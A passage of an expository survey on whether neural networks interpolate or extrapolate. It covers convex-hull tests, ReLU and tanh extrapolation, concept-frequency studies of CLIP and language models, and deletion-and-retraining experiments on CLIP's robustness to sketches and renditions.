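The distances in the 64 features are more informative than whether an image lies inside or outside the hull. Yousefzadeh moved each test image to the nearest point of the hull and asked the network to classify it again. Accuracy did not change when the move was made in feature space, but it fell from above 90% to 33% in pixel space. For 78.3% of the test images, the hull was closer in feature space than the nearest decision boundary, the line at which the network's answer changes. One exception was a photograph of a bird, which was 2.14 units from the hull and only 0.37 from a boundary.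 It had parallel wires above and below the bird, which no training image had in a similar form. After Yousefzadeh removed the wires, the distance to the hull fell to 0.61 and the distance to the boundary rose to 1.23, so the original distance to the hull reflected something a person could recognize as unusual.

For ordinary tables of numbers, the choice of features can have just as large an effect on whether test points count as interpolation. In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) examined eight public regression datasets, randomly split into training and test data. They kept the main directions of variation that together account for 99% of the variance in the training data, and counted the test points inside the hull. The table shows the share of test points inside the hull and the error of the small transformer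 they trained on each dataset. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of roughly 1.

| Dataset | Test points inside the hull, in the main directions | Error, as a fraction of the spread in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 83.2% | 0.05 |
| Energy | 82.3% | 0.07 |
| Naval | 99.6% | 0.18 |
| Power | 97.4% | 0.21 |
| Kin8nm | 51.5% | 0.26 |
| Concrete | 63.5% | 0.32 |
| Protein | 98.0% | 0.59 |
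| Wine | 46.0% | 0.79 |

On the Naval dataset, the share of points inside the convex hull falls from 99.6% to 1.3% when all 14 features are used. Yadav and colleagues point out that whether a point is inside the hull depends on the coordinates. Naval's inputs lie close to a two-dimensional plane. The remaining directions hold less than 1% of the variance, but a point slightly beyond the data's range in any one of them is outside the hull.

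The share of test points inside also poorly predicts which tasks a model will do well on. Nearly all the Protein test points are inside, yet the error is about twelve times as large as on Yacht. Protein's recorded variables may contain too little information about the answer, which more coverage would not fix.

Ignoring directions with almost no variance can remove the feature that makes an input new, as Marcus's even numbers show. The last binary digit is 0 in every training example, so its variance is zero and this procedure would discard it. Without that digit, 15 (1111) is the same as 14 (1110), which was in the training data. The test would therefore count 15 as perfectly covered, even though the network would get it wrong.

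### What models do beyond their data

When an input is outside the data in the features that matter, a model still returns an answer, and its design largely determines what kind. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Freeborn explains that such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function within each. There are finitely many regions, so a straight line extended far enough enters one that it never leaves, and from there the output changes at a constant rate along the line.

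A network with three hidden units is enough to see this. The function

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

gives 0, 1, 4 and 9 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, exactly like x². Between those points, it is never off by more than 0.25. Beyond 2, its slope is fixed at 5, so at x = 10 it gives 44, and the right answer is 100. Training examples between 0 and 3 can't correct this, however many there are. Examples up to 10 could, given more hidden units, but the same thing would then happen somewhere past 10.

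Other designs extrapolate differently. In a network of tanh units, each unit's output levels off as its input grows, so the network's output tends towards a constant. TabPFN, a foundation model for tables that predicts from a supplied set of examples without changing its weights, keeps its predictions within the range of the answers in those examples.

Each of these habits is an inductive bias, and each is right for some problems. Continuing in a straight line is correct if the quantity grows steadily, and levelling off is correct if it saturates. Training data from inside the range often can't tell which is the case. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with sin(x) and the polynomial

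x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Between −π and π, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Suppose someone takes 1,000 measurements between −π and π, with random errors of about 0.1 each, and wants to know which of two curves produced them. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably any method can tell the curves apart, including the usual check of a fitted model on held-out data from the same range. For at least one of the two curves, the probability that the method identifies it correctly is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where n is the number of measurements, ε is the typical gap between the curves in that range, σ is the typical error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ε is about 0.0014, so the limit is 59%, only slightly better than the 50% from guessing. At x = 5, the curves are about 1 apart, so a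 single measurement there would almost certainly identify the right one.

### Wrapping a line onto a circle

Aguilar and colleagues trained or prompted several models on noiseless values of sin(x) between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. They first gave the models x as input, then the pair (sin x, cos x), a point on a circle. The errors below are the average error divided by the average size of the right answer, so a model that always answered zero would score 100%.

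| Model | Error beyond the data, given x | Error beyond the data, given (sin x, cos x) |
|---|---|---|
| Network of tanh units | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM, a foundation model for time series | 8.9% | 1.0% |

Inside the training range, the tanh network's error was 0.3% with or without the new columns, and TabPFN's was 0.2% or less, so these errors gave no indication of the difference outside the range. The weights of the two foundation models did not change. The new columns worked because they represent x as a position on a circle, and positions repeat every 2π. The input x = 4 lies outside the training range, but it has the same position on the circle as x = 4 − 2π, or about −2.28, which lies inside. Every test input matches a point in the training range in this way, so the training data fully cover the test inputs when distance is measured in the new columns.

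An obvious objection to this experiment is that one of the two supplied columns is the answer, so TabPFN only had to copy it. If the polynomial had been the true curve, using the circle would have caused large errors, because it maps π and 3π to the same point although the correct answers are about 0.007 and 796. Covering the test inputs helps only if inputs at the same point on the circle have the same answer.

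TimesFM did fairly well without being given the circle. When its examples came from the polynomial, it still forecast something close to a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. It seems to have acquired a bias toward repeating patterns in pretraining, which is useful for many real series but produces the wrong forecast for this polynomial.

In a second experiment, the true relation was y = x², with training values of x between 1 and 2 and test values between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns the relation into a straight line, log y = 2 log x, but the test inputs still lie outside the training range, because log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test. A straight line fitted to the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. TabPFN, given the same logarithms, had an error of 85.4%, about as bad as without them.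 A model that always answered 4, the largest true value in the training range, would have an error of about 90%.

The straight line's success is hard to explain by coverage, because the test inputs were beyond the training data in both x and log x. The line got them nearly right because its inductive bias matched the relation. Aguilar and colleagues found the same thing with real planets. They fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit close to their stars and predicted the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. Given the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass, a linear fit was off by 3.8% and a neural network by 60.9%. Kepler's third law is linear in those logarithms, and a linear model has to continue that relation beyond the training data, while a network can depart from it.

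Even with the right features, filling the space they define can take a lot of data. For a benchmark with d periodic variables, Aguilar and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 4^d examples, even when each variable is represented on its own circle. This is about 65,000 examples for eight variables and a trillion for twenty. Chollet's account therefore holds only if the latent manifold has few dimensions or the model has an inductive bias that reduces how much of the manifold the data must fill.

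### Whether the coverage account can be wrong

The latent-manifold account can be accused of circularity. Someone can explain a model's success on an input by saying that the input lay inside the data on the manifold the model learned, and explain a failure by saying that the input was off that manifold. If "inside" only means "where the learned features work", the account could not have predicted either outcome, and no result could count against it.

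This objection applies only partly to Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment. He used test accuracy to judge how many dimensions were enough, but he trained the autoencoder without labels, and the distances didn't depend on whether the network's answers were correct. Accuracy could therefore have been unrelated to distance, but the two were mostly related.

Yousefzadeh also reports a case that counts against a simple version of the account. An adversarial image is one altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. One test image lay 0.845 units from the hull in the learned features, and its adversarial version, which the network classified as an aeroplane, lay closer, at 0.640. Standard methods of making such images tend to move them towards the training data in this space. A defender could reply that the network just learned poor features, which may be true, but revising the features after every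 failure would make the account circular again. A better reply is that the adversarial image was only 0.0001 units from a decision boundary, compared with 2.494 for the original, which suggests measuring that distance as well.

A medical example shows the coverage account at its best. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth, which stains its slides differently. They scored it by how often it ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one, where chance gives 0.5. The score was 0.998 on images from the training hospitals and 0.754 on those from the new one, whose colours lay 3.0 standard deviations from the training colours. A correction based on the physics of dyes, fitted to a single training image, reduced this distance to 0.4 and raised the score to 0.984. A random colour transformation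 of the same form gave a score of 0.631, worse than no correction. Colour is defined independently of the network's success, anyone can measure the distance without knowing the diagnoses, and reducing it recovered most of the lost score. Another simple colour correction worked equally well, so the physics was not essential.

Another of their experiments shows that a distance that works for one model may not work for another. They trained a small transformer on yeast DNA to recognize stretches that code for proteins, and tested it on five other organisms. The table orders the organisms by how far their GC content (the percentage of letters in the genome that are G or C) is from the yeast's 38%, and gives the same kind of score for two versions of the model.

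| Organism | Distance from the yeast's GC content | Standard model | Model with features based on the genetic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S. cerevisiae* (the training yeast) | 0 points | 0.745 | 0.962 |
| *S. pombe* | 2 | 0.823 | 0.953 |
| *B. subtilis* | 6 | 0.667 | 0.926 |
| *E. coli* | 12 | 0.599 | 0.839 |
| *P. falciparum* | 19 | 0.606 | 0.960 |
| *M. tuberculosis* | 27 | 0.459 | 0.750 |

The standard model's score falls almost steadily as GC content moves away from the training value. The other model scores as well on *P. falciparum* as on the training yeast, even though their GC contents differ by 19 points. The comparison covers only six organisms, and they were ordered by GC content after the scores were known, which a proper test should rule out.

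The coverage account is testable only if researchers fix the features and the distance before seeing the results. The features could be measured quantities such as colour or GC content, or the embeddings of a particular model. Researchers can't identify the right features from fit to the training data. In one run of the benchmark with periodic variables, features with a frequency 10% too low gave a smaller error than the correct ones inside the training range (0.004 against 0.008), but an error about thirty times larger outside it.

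Aguilar and colleagues suggest choosing between candidate features by holding back a strip of data just past the edge of the training range. In 300 trials on a sine wave, with the circle, two kinds of polynomial features and the plain input as candidates, this method chose the circle every time. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests on portions of the training range, chose it in 81.3% of the trials. The method needs data from beyond the edge and a correct candidate, and neither is guaranteed in practice.

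The prediction must also be falsifiable. Suppose someone ranks 1,000 test inputs by distance, and a model then makes 50 errors on them. If distance is irrelevant, the furthest 100 inputs should contain about 5 of the errors, give or take 2. Finding 15 would be strong evidence that the distance identifies inputs the model is more likely to get wrong, while finding 5 would mean that it is useless for this model and task. Researchers could then try other features, but they would need new test inputs.

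## Counting how often the training data contain what is being tested

Researchers can fix their measure of coverage before they test a model by counting the training examples that contain each concept in the test. They need access to the training data, but they don't have to choose how to measure distance. They then plot the model's accuracy on each concept against the logarithm of its count. If models do best where their data are dense, as the coverage account holds, accuracy should rise with the count. The hull account predicts no such relation, because nearly every test input lies outside the hull, whether its subject is common or rare.

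### Concepts in images and captions

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, applied this procedure to models that connect pictures with text. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 tests appeared in five collections of captioned images, each containing between 3 million and 400 million pairs. They then tested 24 image generators and ten versions of CLIP, all trained on those collections. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into embeddings in one shared space and classifies a photograph by picking the class name whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the model gets no labelled examples from the test, although its training data may include thousands of captioned pictures of the same thing.

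To count a concept in captions, Udandarao and colleagues reduced words to their dictionary forms and built an index from each word to the captions containing it. For a name like "Irish wolfhound", they kept only captions with both words. To find concepts in images, they used RAM++, an image-tagging model, and gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4. They counted a training pair only if both its caption and its image matched the concept. This requirement matters because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and image share no concept.

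For every CLIP model and every collection, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of matching pairs. The table gives the average classification accuracy, in percent, for concepts grouped by that number.

| Training data | Model | None found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M | ResNet-50 | 12.9 | 21.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 50.4 |
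| YFCC-15M | ResNet-50 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 34.3 | 40.0 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B-32 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L-14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

These figures allow a small test of the relation. Take the first row, place each group at its midpoint on the logarithmic scale (about 3, 30 and 300 examples), and fit a line to those three groups only. With n as the number of examples, the line is

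accuracy = 22.3 + 9.5 × (log₁₀ n − 1.5).

For the last group, with a midpoint of about 3,000 examples, it predicts 41.4%, and the measured accuracy was 44.3%. Across all ten CLIP models, the same method gives predictions that range from 0.7 points too high to 4.9 points too low.

By this line, a concept needs about 200 examples for 30% accuracy, 2,300 for 40% and 25,000 for 50%. Each 10-point gain takes about eleven times as many examples, which is what Udandarao and colleagues mean by an exponential need for data. However, the line compares different concepts, so it can't establish that adding examples of one concept would improve accuracy on that concept at the same rate.

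The two LAION models in the table have almost the same slope, about 6 points for each tenfold increase in examples, although the second has nearly three times as many parameters (adjustable weights). Greater size seems to have raised scores at every frequency without reducing the gain from more examples. Udandarao and colleagues leave open how model size affects the slope, and a comparison of so few models doesn't settle it.

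They ran two checks on the main result. First, models might do well on common concepts only because the training data contain near copies of the test images, so they tested a CLIP model trained on 200 million pairs minus the 50 million most similar to test images. Its accuracy was much lower overall but still rose with the logarithm of the concept count. Second, the web collections resemble each other. A concept that is rare in one is usually rare in the others, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent collections would be. They therefore tested a model trained on 30 million machine-generated pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, and the trend still held.

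For image generators the trend was weaker, and human ratings from an existing benchmark were inconsistent. Udandarao and colleagues therefore had six people judge Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures. Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of captions that named the person.

### When the count is zero

The larger LAION model in the table gets 60.4% on concepts with a count of zero, slightly more than on concepts with one to ten examples. If a model needed examples of a concept to recognize it, its accuracy on concepts with no examples should be close to chance. Chance is at most 10% on each of the 17 classification tests, which all have at least ten classes, and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Udandarao and colleagues describe accuracy at zero as significantly lower than elsewhere, which is true of the three smaller collections but not of LAION-400M.

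One explanation is that the count is wrong. Udandarao and colleagues set their image tagger to avoid false matches, which makes it miss real ones. If their procedure found only one in fifty of the true examples, a concept with 40 pictures in the training data would have a count of zero almost half the time. The other explanation is that the model generalizes. A model that has seen many grebes, and many birds with red necks, might recognize a red-necked grebe the first time it sees one. The two explanations support opposite conclusions about what CLIP can do, and the table is consistent with both.

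Udandarao and colleagues also built a test of 130,000 photographs covering 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, but by very different amounts. Two models of the same size and design, trained on different selections of web data, differed by 3 percentage points on ImageNet (76% and 79%) but by 16 on the rare concepts (47% and 63%).

### Facts, sums and ciphers

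Researchers had already found similar relations in language models that are now old. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. That is ten points for each tenfold increase, about the same as for the ResNet-50 trained on CC-3M. Retraining a model without the relevant documents lowered its accuracy, so the relation is probably at least partly causal.

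Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly as models grew. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people. The paper's introduction gives 10^15 as an example, and other models and question sets gave other figures. A small error in the slope would greatly change the BLOOM estimate, because the fitted models differ in size by a factor of about 300 and the estimate extends the line by a further factor of several million.

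In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) applied the method to arithmetic. They gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" and counted how often the numbers appeared near each other in its training text. Each prompt included eight worked examples. The gap in the table is accuracy on the 10% of cases with the most frequent terms minus accuracy on the 10% with the least frequent. For conversions, the terms are the number and the unit.

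| Task | Accuracy | Gap between frequent and rare terms |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 80.8 points |
| Addition | 89.6% | 26.5 points |
| Hours to minutes | 36.3% | 74.6 points |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 points |

A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the training text, so the model did not lack examples in the ordinary sense. Razeghi and colleagues are right not to claim that frequency causes the difference in accuracy, since numbers like 10 and 20 are frequent in text and also easy to multiply by.

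Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model learned this as a rule. But accuracy on this task is 99.6%, so any gap between common and rare cases must be small. Even if every error fell in the rarest tenth of cases, accuracy there would still be about 96%.

A model's accuracy can depend on how common the answer is, as well as how common the question is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so they tend to produce probable text even when probability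 is irrelevant to the task.

In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of these tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The frequency of the task mattered much less than in earlier models. On forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, a much rarer exercise. But it used far more tokens (words or fragments of words) on the rare version, so that version was still harder for it. On a harder sorting task, with lists of words that all begin with "i", o1 was also less accurate in reverse alphabetical order than in the usual order.

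Chollet limited his interpolation account to models that answer in a single pass. The cipher results suggest that some dependence on familiar text remains in a model that reasons before answering. But these results date from September 2024, and current reasoning models may be so accurate on these tasks that any remaining effect would appear only in the number of tokens they use.

### Whether the slope has flattened

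Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that models recall frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, a language model with open training data, through six stages of its pretraining. Recall rose linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency in each language. This relation appeared early and grew stronger during training, whereas it would probably have weakened if further training had narrowed the gap in recall between rare and common facts.

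*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall of common topics stops improving much as models grow, because it is already good. Larger models can recall scientific papers with fewer citations than smaller models can, but reliable recall of rare topics takes a disproportionate increase in size. A single line fitted to recall against model size for both kinds of topic would therefore have too shallow a slope for rare ones, and an average score over both would make the model look more reliable on rare topics than it is.

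Other recent work on language models is consistent with this. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) finds that failures on rare knowledge have persisted while average performance has improved. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's undisclosed parameter count from its answers to questions about obscure facts. Nobody appears to have repeated the full concept count on newer CLIP-style models, so it is unknown whether their slope has changed.

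Many current systems also search for documents before they answer, which weakens the link between accuracy and how often a fact appears in the pretraining data. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy no longer rose with the number of relevant training documents but fell slightly. When an ordinary search method supplied the text instead, models still improved most on rare facts, but the search was slightly less likely to find the right text for those facts. For systems like these, the number of relevant documents they can search may predict failures better than the number in their training data.

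### How a count can mislead

Rare things may be hard for reasons other than rarity. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by measuring how well people answered the same questions when given the background text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so difficulty doesn't explain why the models did worst there. Udandarao and colleagues have no comparable check for images. Their 290 rarest concepts include many bird species and aircraft types that are easy to confuse with one another, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. If people given a few reference pictures made the same mistakes, rarity would not be the main cause.

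Matching words can also miss examples or count the wrong ones. A model may learn a fact from a document in another language that doesn't contain the English name. Words such as "watch", "bear" and "fly" have several meanings, and Udandarao and colleagues think this helps explain why accuracy dipped for the most frequent concepts in two of their collections. Kandpal and colleagues inspected 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some. Good accuracy at a count of zero suggests that the count is missing examples, but the LAION figures show that it is not proof.

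Counting how often a single name appears can fail to predict accuracy even when every match is correct. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning only the subject, or only the answer, no longer correlated with accuracy. A model may fail a question about Dante's neighbour even if its training data mention Dante a million times. For images, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how much more often two concepts appear together in LAION-400M than their separate frequencies would predict. CLIP's accuracy on synthetic images of such pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure.

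A count of names also leaves out the situations in which the named things appear. In the tumour experiment described earlier, a network did much worse on slides from a hospital with a different staining method. Counting the training images labelled "tumour" would not have predicted this drop, because the label is the same and only the colours differ. A tester would have to count tumours by hospital or by stain, which requires knowing in advance which conditions matter.

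### Facts and procedures

A person who learns how to find the slope of a line can do it for any two points, whereas learning that Everest is the tallest mountain teaches only that fact. If models learn similarly, how often a particular calculation appears in the training data should matter less than how many documents show how to do that kind of calculation.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had more or less weight in training. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple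 mathematical ones.

The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, sometimes in Spanish or Portuguese. The answer to a mathematical question appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7, but Ruis and colleagues found them in documents further down the ranking.

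The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often explained the method. For each of the 20 questions about slopes, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model's answer included some that gave the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) or code for it. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whatever their numbers, while the answers to most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents.

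The experiment's main weakness is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not produce the same pattern. The experiment also left out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

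This result may differ from GPT-J's dependence on frequent numbers because Ruis and colleagues chose only types of question that their models got right at least 80% of the time, whereas GPT-J got 43% of multiplications right. A model may apply a general method where it has learned one, and otherwise rely on number patterns that are common in its data. That would explain both findings, though nobody has tested it on one model throughout its training. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) adds some evidence that methods can be learned separately from facts. Pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, which varied with the kind of sequence.

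What to count therefore depends on the task. A bank that wants a model to recall when small companies were founded should count documents that give both the company and the date. If it wants the model to calculate compound interest, it should look for worked examples and code that do the calculation, since searching for each customer's exact sum would be pointless. None of these studies plots accuracy against the number of examples of a method, so how many a model needs is still unknown.

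## Removing examples from the training data and retraining

Deleting training examples, unlike counting them, separates the effect of coverage from the difficulty of the test. If a model's accuracy on 1,000 sketches falls after researchers retrain it without any sketches, the difficulty of those sketches can't be the cause, because the test is the same.

Researchers choose a measure of similarity, delete the training examples most similar to the test examples, and retrain the model from scratch. They compare it with a model retrained after deleting the same number of random examples, because a smaller training set usually lowers accuracy by itself. Suppose a model trained on 100 million pictures gets 60% of the test sketches right. Without the 10 million pictures most like the sketches it gets 45%, and without 10 million random pictures it gets 59%. Of the 15-point drop, 1 point comes from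 the smaller training set and 14 come from removing the similar pictures.

The hull account gives no reason to expect such a loss, because an input outside the convex hull of the training points stays outside when researchers delete some of those points. The coverage account predicts a loss if the deleted examples were close to the test inputs in the features that matter.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

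Most deletion experiments on foundation models concern CLIP. Image classifiers had long been less accurate on images unlike those they were trained on, and in 2021 CLIP seemed to have overcome much of this weakness. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and tested it on seven collections of images that differ from ImageNet, including sketches, video frames and objects seen from odd angles. A standard network trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet's own test images. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these collections by up to 75%.

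Radford and colleagues also checked whether CLIP had seen the test images during training. Without retraining the model, they compared its accuracy on test images that had a near copy in the training data with its accuracy on those that did not. Typically about 2% of a test's images had near copies, and these raised the overall score by at most 0.6 points. This comparison is open to the same objection as counting because, as Radford and colleagues warn, the copied images may be easier or harder than the rest. In one video test, many of the "copies" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the copied items than on the others.

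To find the cause of CLIP's robustness, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five candidates: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions, the wording of the prompts, and the training objective. They used a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from an ImageNet-trained model that does equally well on ImageNet.

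The subtraction is there because models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on shifted tests too. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a remake of the original test, while CLIP loses about 6.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained a CLIP model on the pictures with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

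They then used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr pictures that does make CLIP models more robust. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then taught it class names using only the 1.7 million pictures whose captions matched exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Removing most of the language therefore hardly affected robustness, whereas changing the pictures did. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same, so the number of pictures was not the cause either.

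Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of CLIP's training data, but they compared whole collections. A model might learn more general features from a varied collection, or the collection might just contain more pictures like those in the tests. Distinguishing these two explanations requires deleting the similar pictures and retraining on the rest.

### Deleting similar pictures, then a whole style

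In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed examples from LAION-400M and retrained CLIP. They first removed duplicates, which left about 200 million image-text pairs. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way. Before they deleted anything, CLIP was already more accurate on test pictures that were more similar to the training data. It got 35% of test sketches right when the closest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a near duplicate.

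They chose what to delete by comparison with ImageNet, whose training pictures are mostly photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that. If ImageNet's closest picture had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted a LAION picture at 0.7 but could keep one at 0.5. Afterwards, no LAION picture was more similar to any test sketch than ImageNet's closest picture was.

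Removing close matches to the test sketches cut 8.3 million of the 201 million training pairs, or about 4%. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%, so CLIP's advantage over such a model, called its effective robustness, fell only from roughly 36 points to 31. Close matches to individual test sketches therefore explain little of that advantage. The CLIP model trained on all 201 million pairs had slightly more data, but this can't matter much, since removing about half of LAION-400M as duplicates had lowered accuracy on the sketches by less than one point.

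Other sketches remained in the training data, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether CLIP could be recognizing sketches of dogs by combining what it had learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Removing every sketch would require a classifier that recognizes the style, and in 2023 they doubted that anyone could define the style clearly enough to build one.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built one for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They counted a picture as natural if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION by hand, trained classifiers on most of these, and kept only the LAION pictures the classifiers sorted with high confidence. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million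 renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of CLIP models trained on three sets of 57 million pairs.

| Training data | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

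Removing the renditions cut accuracy on rendition tests by more than half but did not reduce it on natural ones. Adding back only the renditions (middle row) restored the lost accuracy. This matters because the natural-only set also lacks many ambiguous pictures, such as collages, that the random selection contains.

These losses are compatible with the small drop in the 2023 experiment, because that experiment left most of the renditions in place, while the 2024 experiment removed nearly all of them. By the 2024 classifier's strictest count, renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION before the 2023 deletions for all the test sets and at least 6.4% after them, or around 11 million pictures. The table also suggests that a model needs far fewer, since the random selection contains an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions and the set with 13 million does only about one point better. Accuracy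 on renditions seems to rise steeply with the first few million and then level off.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale data creates only an "illusion" of generalization to new styles. Their evidence for a large effect is strong. At every training set size from 4 million to 57 million pairs, a model trained only on natural images correctly classified about 40% as many renditions, on most of the tests, as one trained on a random selection of the same size. But some of what models learn from photographs does carry over to drawings, because 17.8% accuracy is well above guessing among hundreds of classes, and models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

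The filtering was also imperfect. About 5% of the held-out pictures that the classifier accepted as natural were not, and the same error rate would leave nearly 3 million such pictures in the training set. If many of those were renditions, a model trained without any would score lower than 17.8%.

### Separating coverage from diversity

Deleting a whole style from the training data removes examples close to the test images. It also reduces variety, which might have taught the model to ignore texture and attend to shape. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated these effects by building training sets of comparable size from photographs and five other styles. The table gives accuracy on the same test sketches after three kinds of training.

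| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no set of sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

The other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points without any added sketches, and adding sketches raised it another 14.2. So diversity explains a good part of the gap, but coverage explains more. Collecting paintings and clip art would help with sketches, but collecting sketches of the right objects would help more.

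Accuracy on Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings, stayed low even when the training data included all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the networks' intermediate features for these drawings had little in common with those for the same objects in other styles. The original CLIP had a similar weakness with handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its training data. It classified 88% of MNIST images correctly, less than a simple linear classifier on raw pixels, though much more than the 10% expected from guessing.

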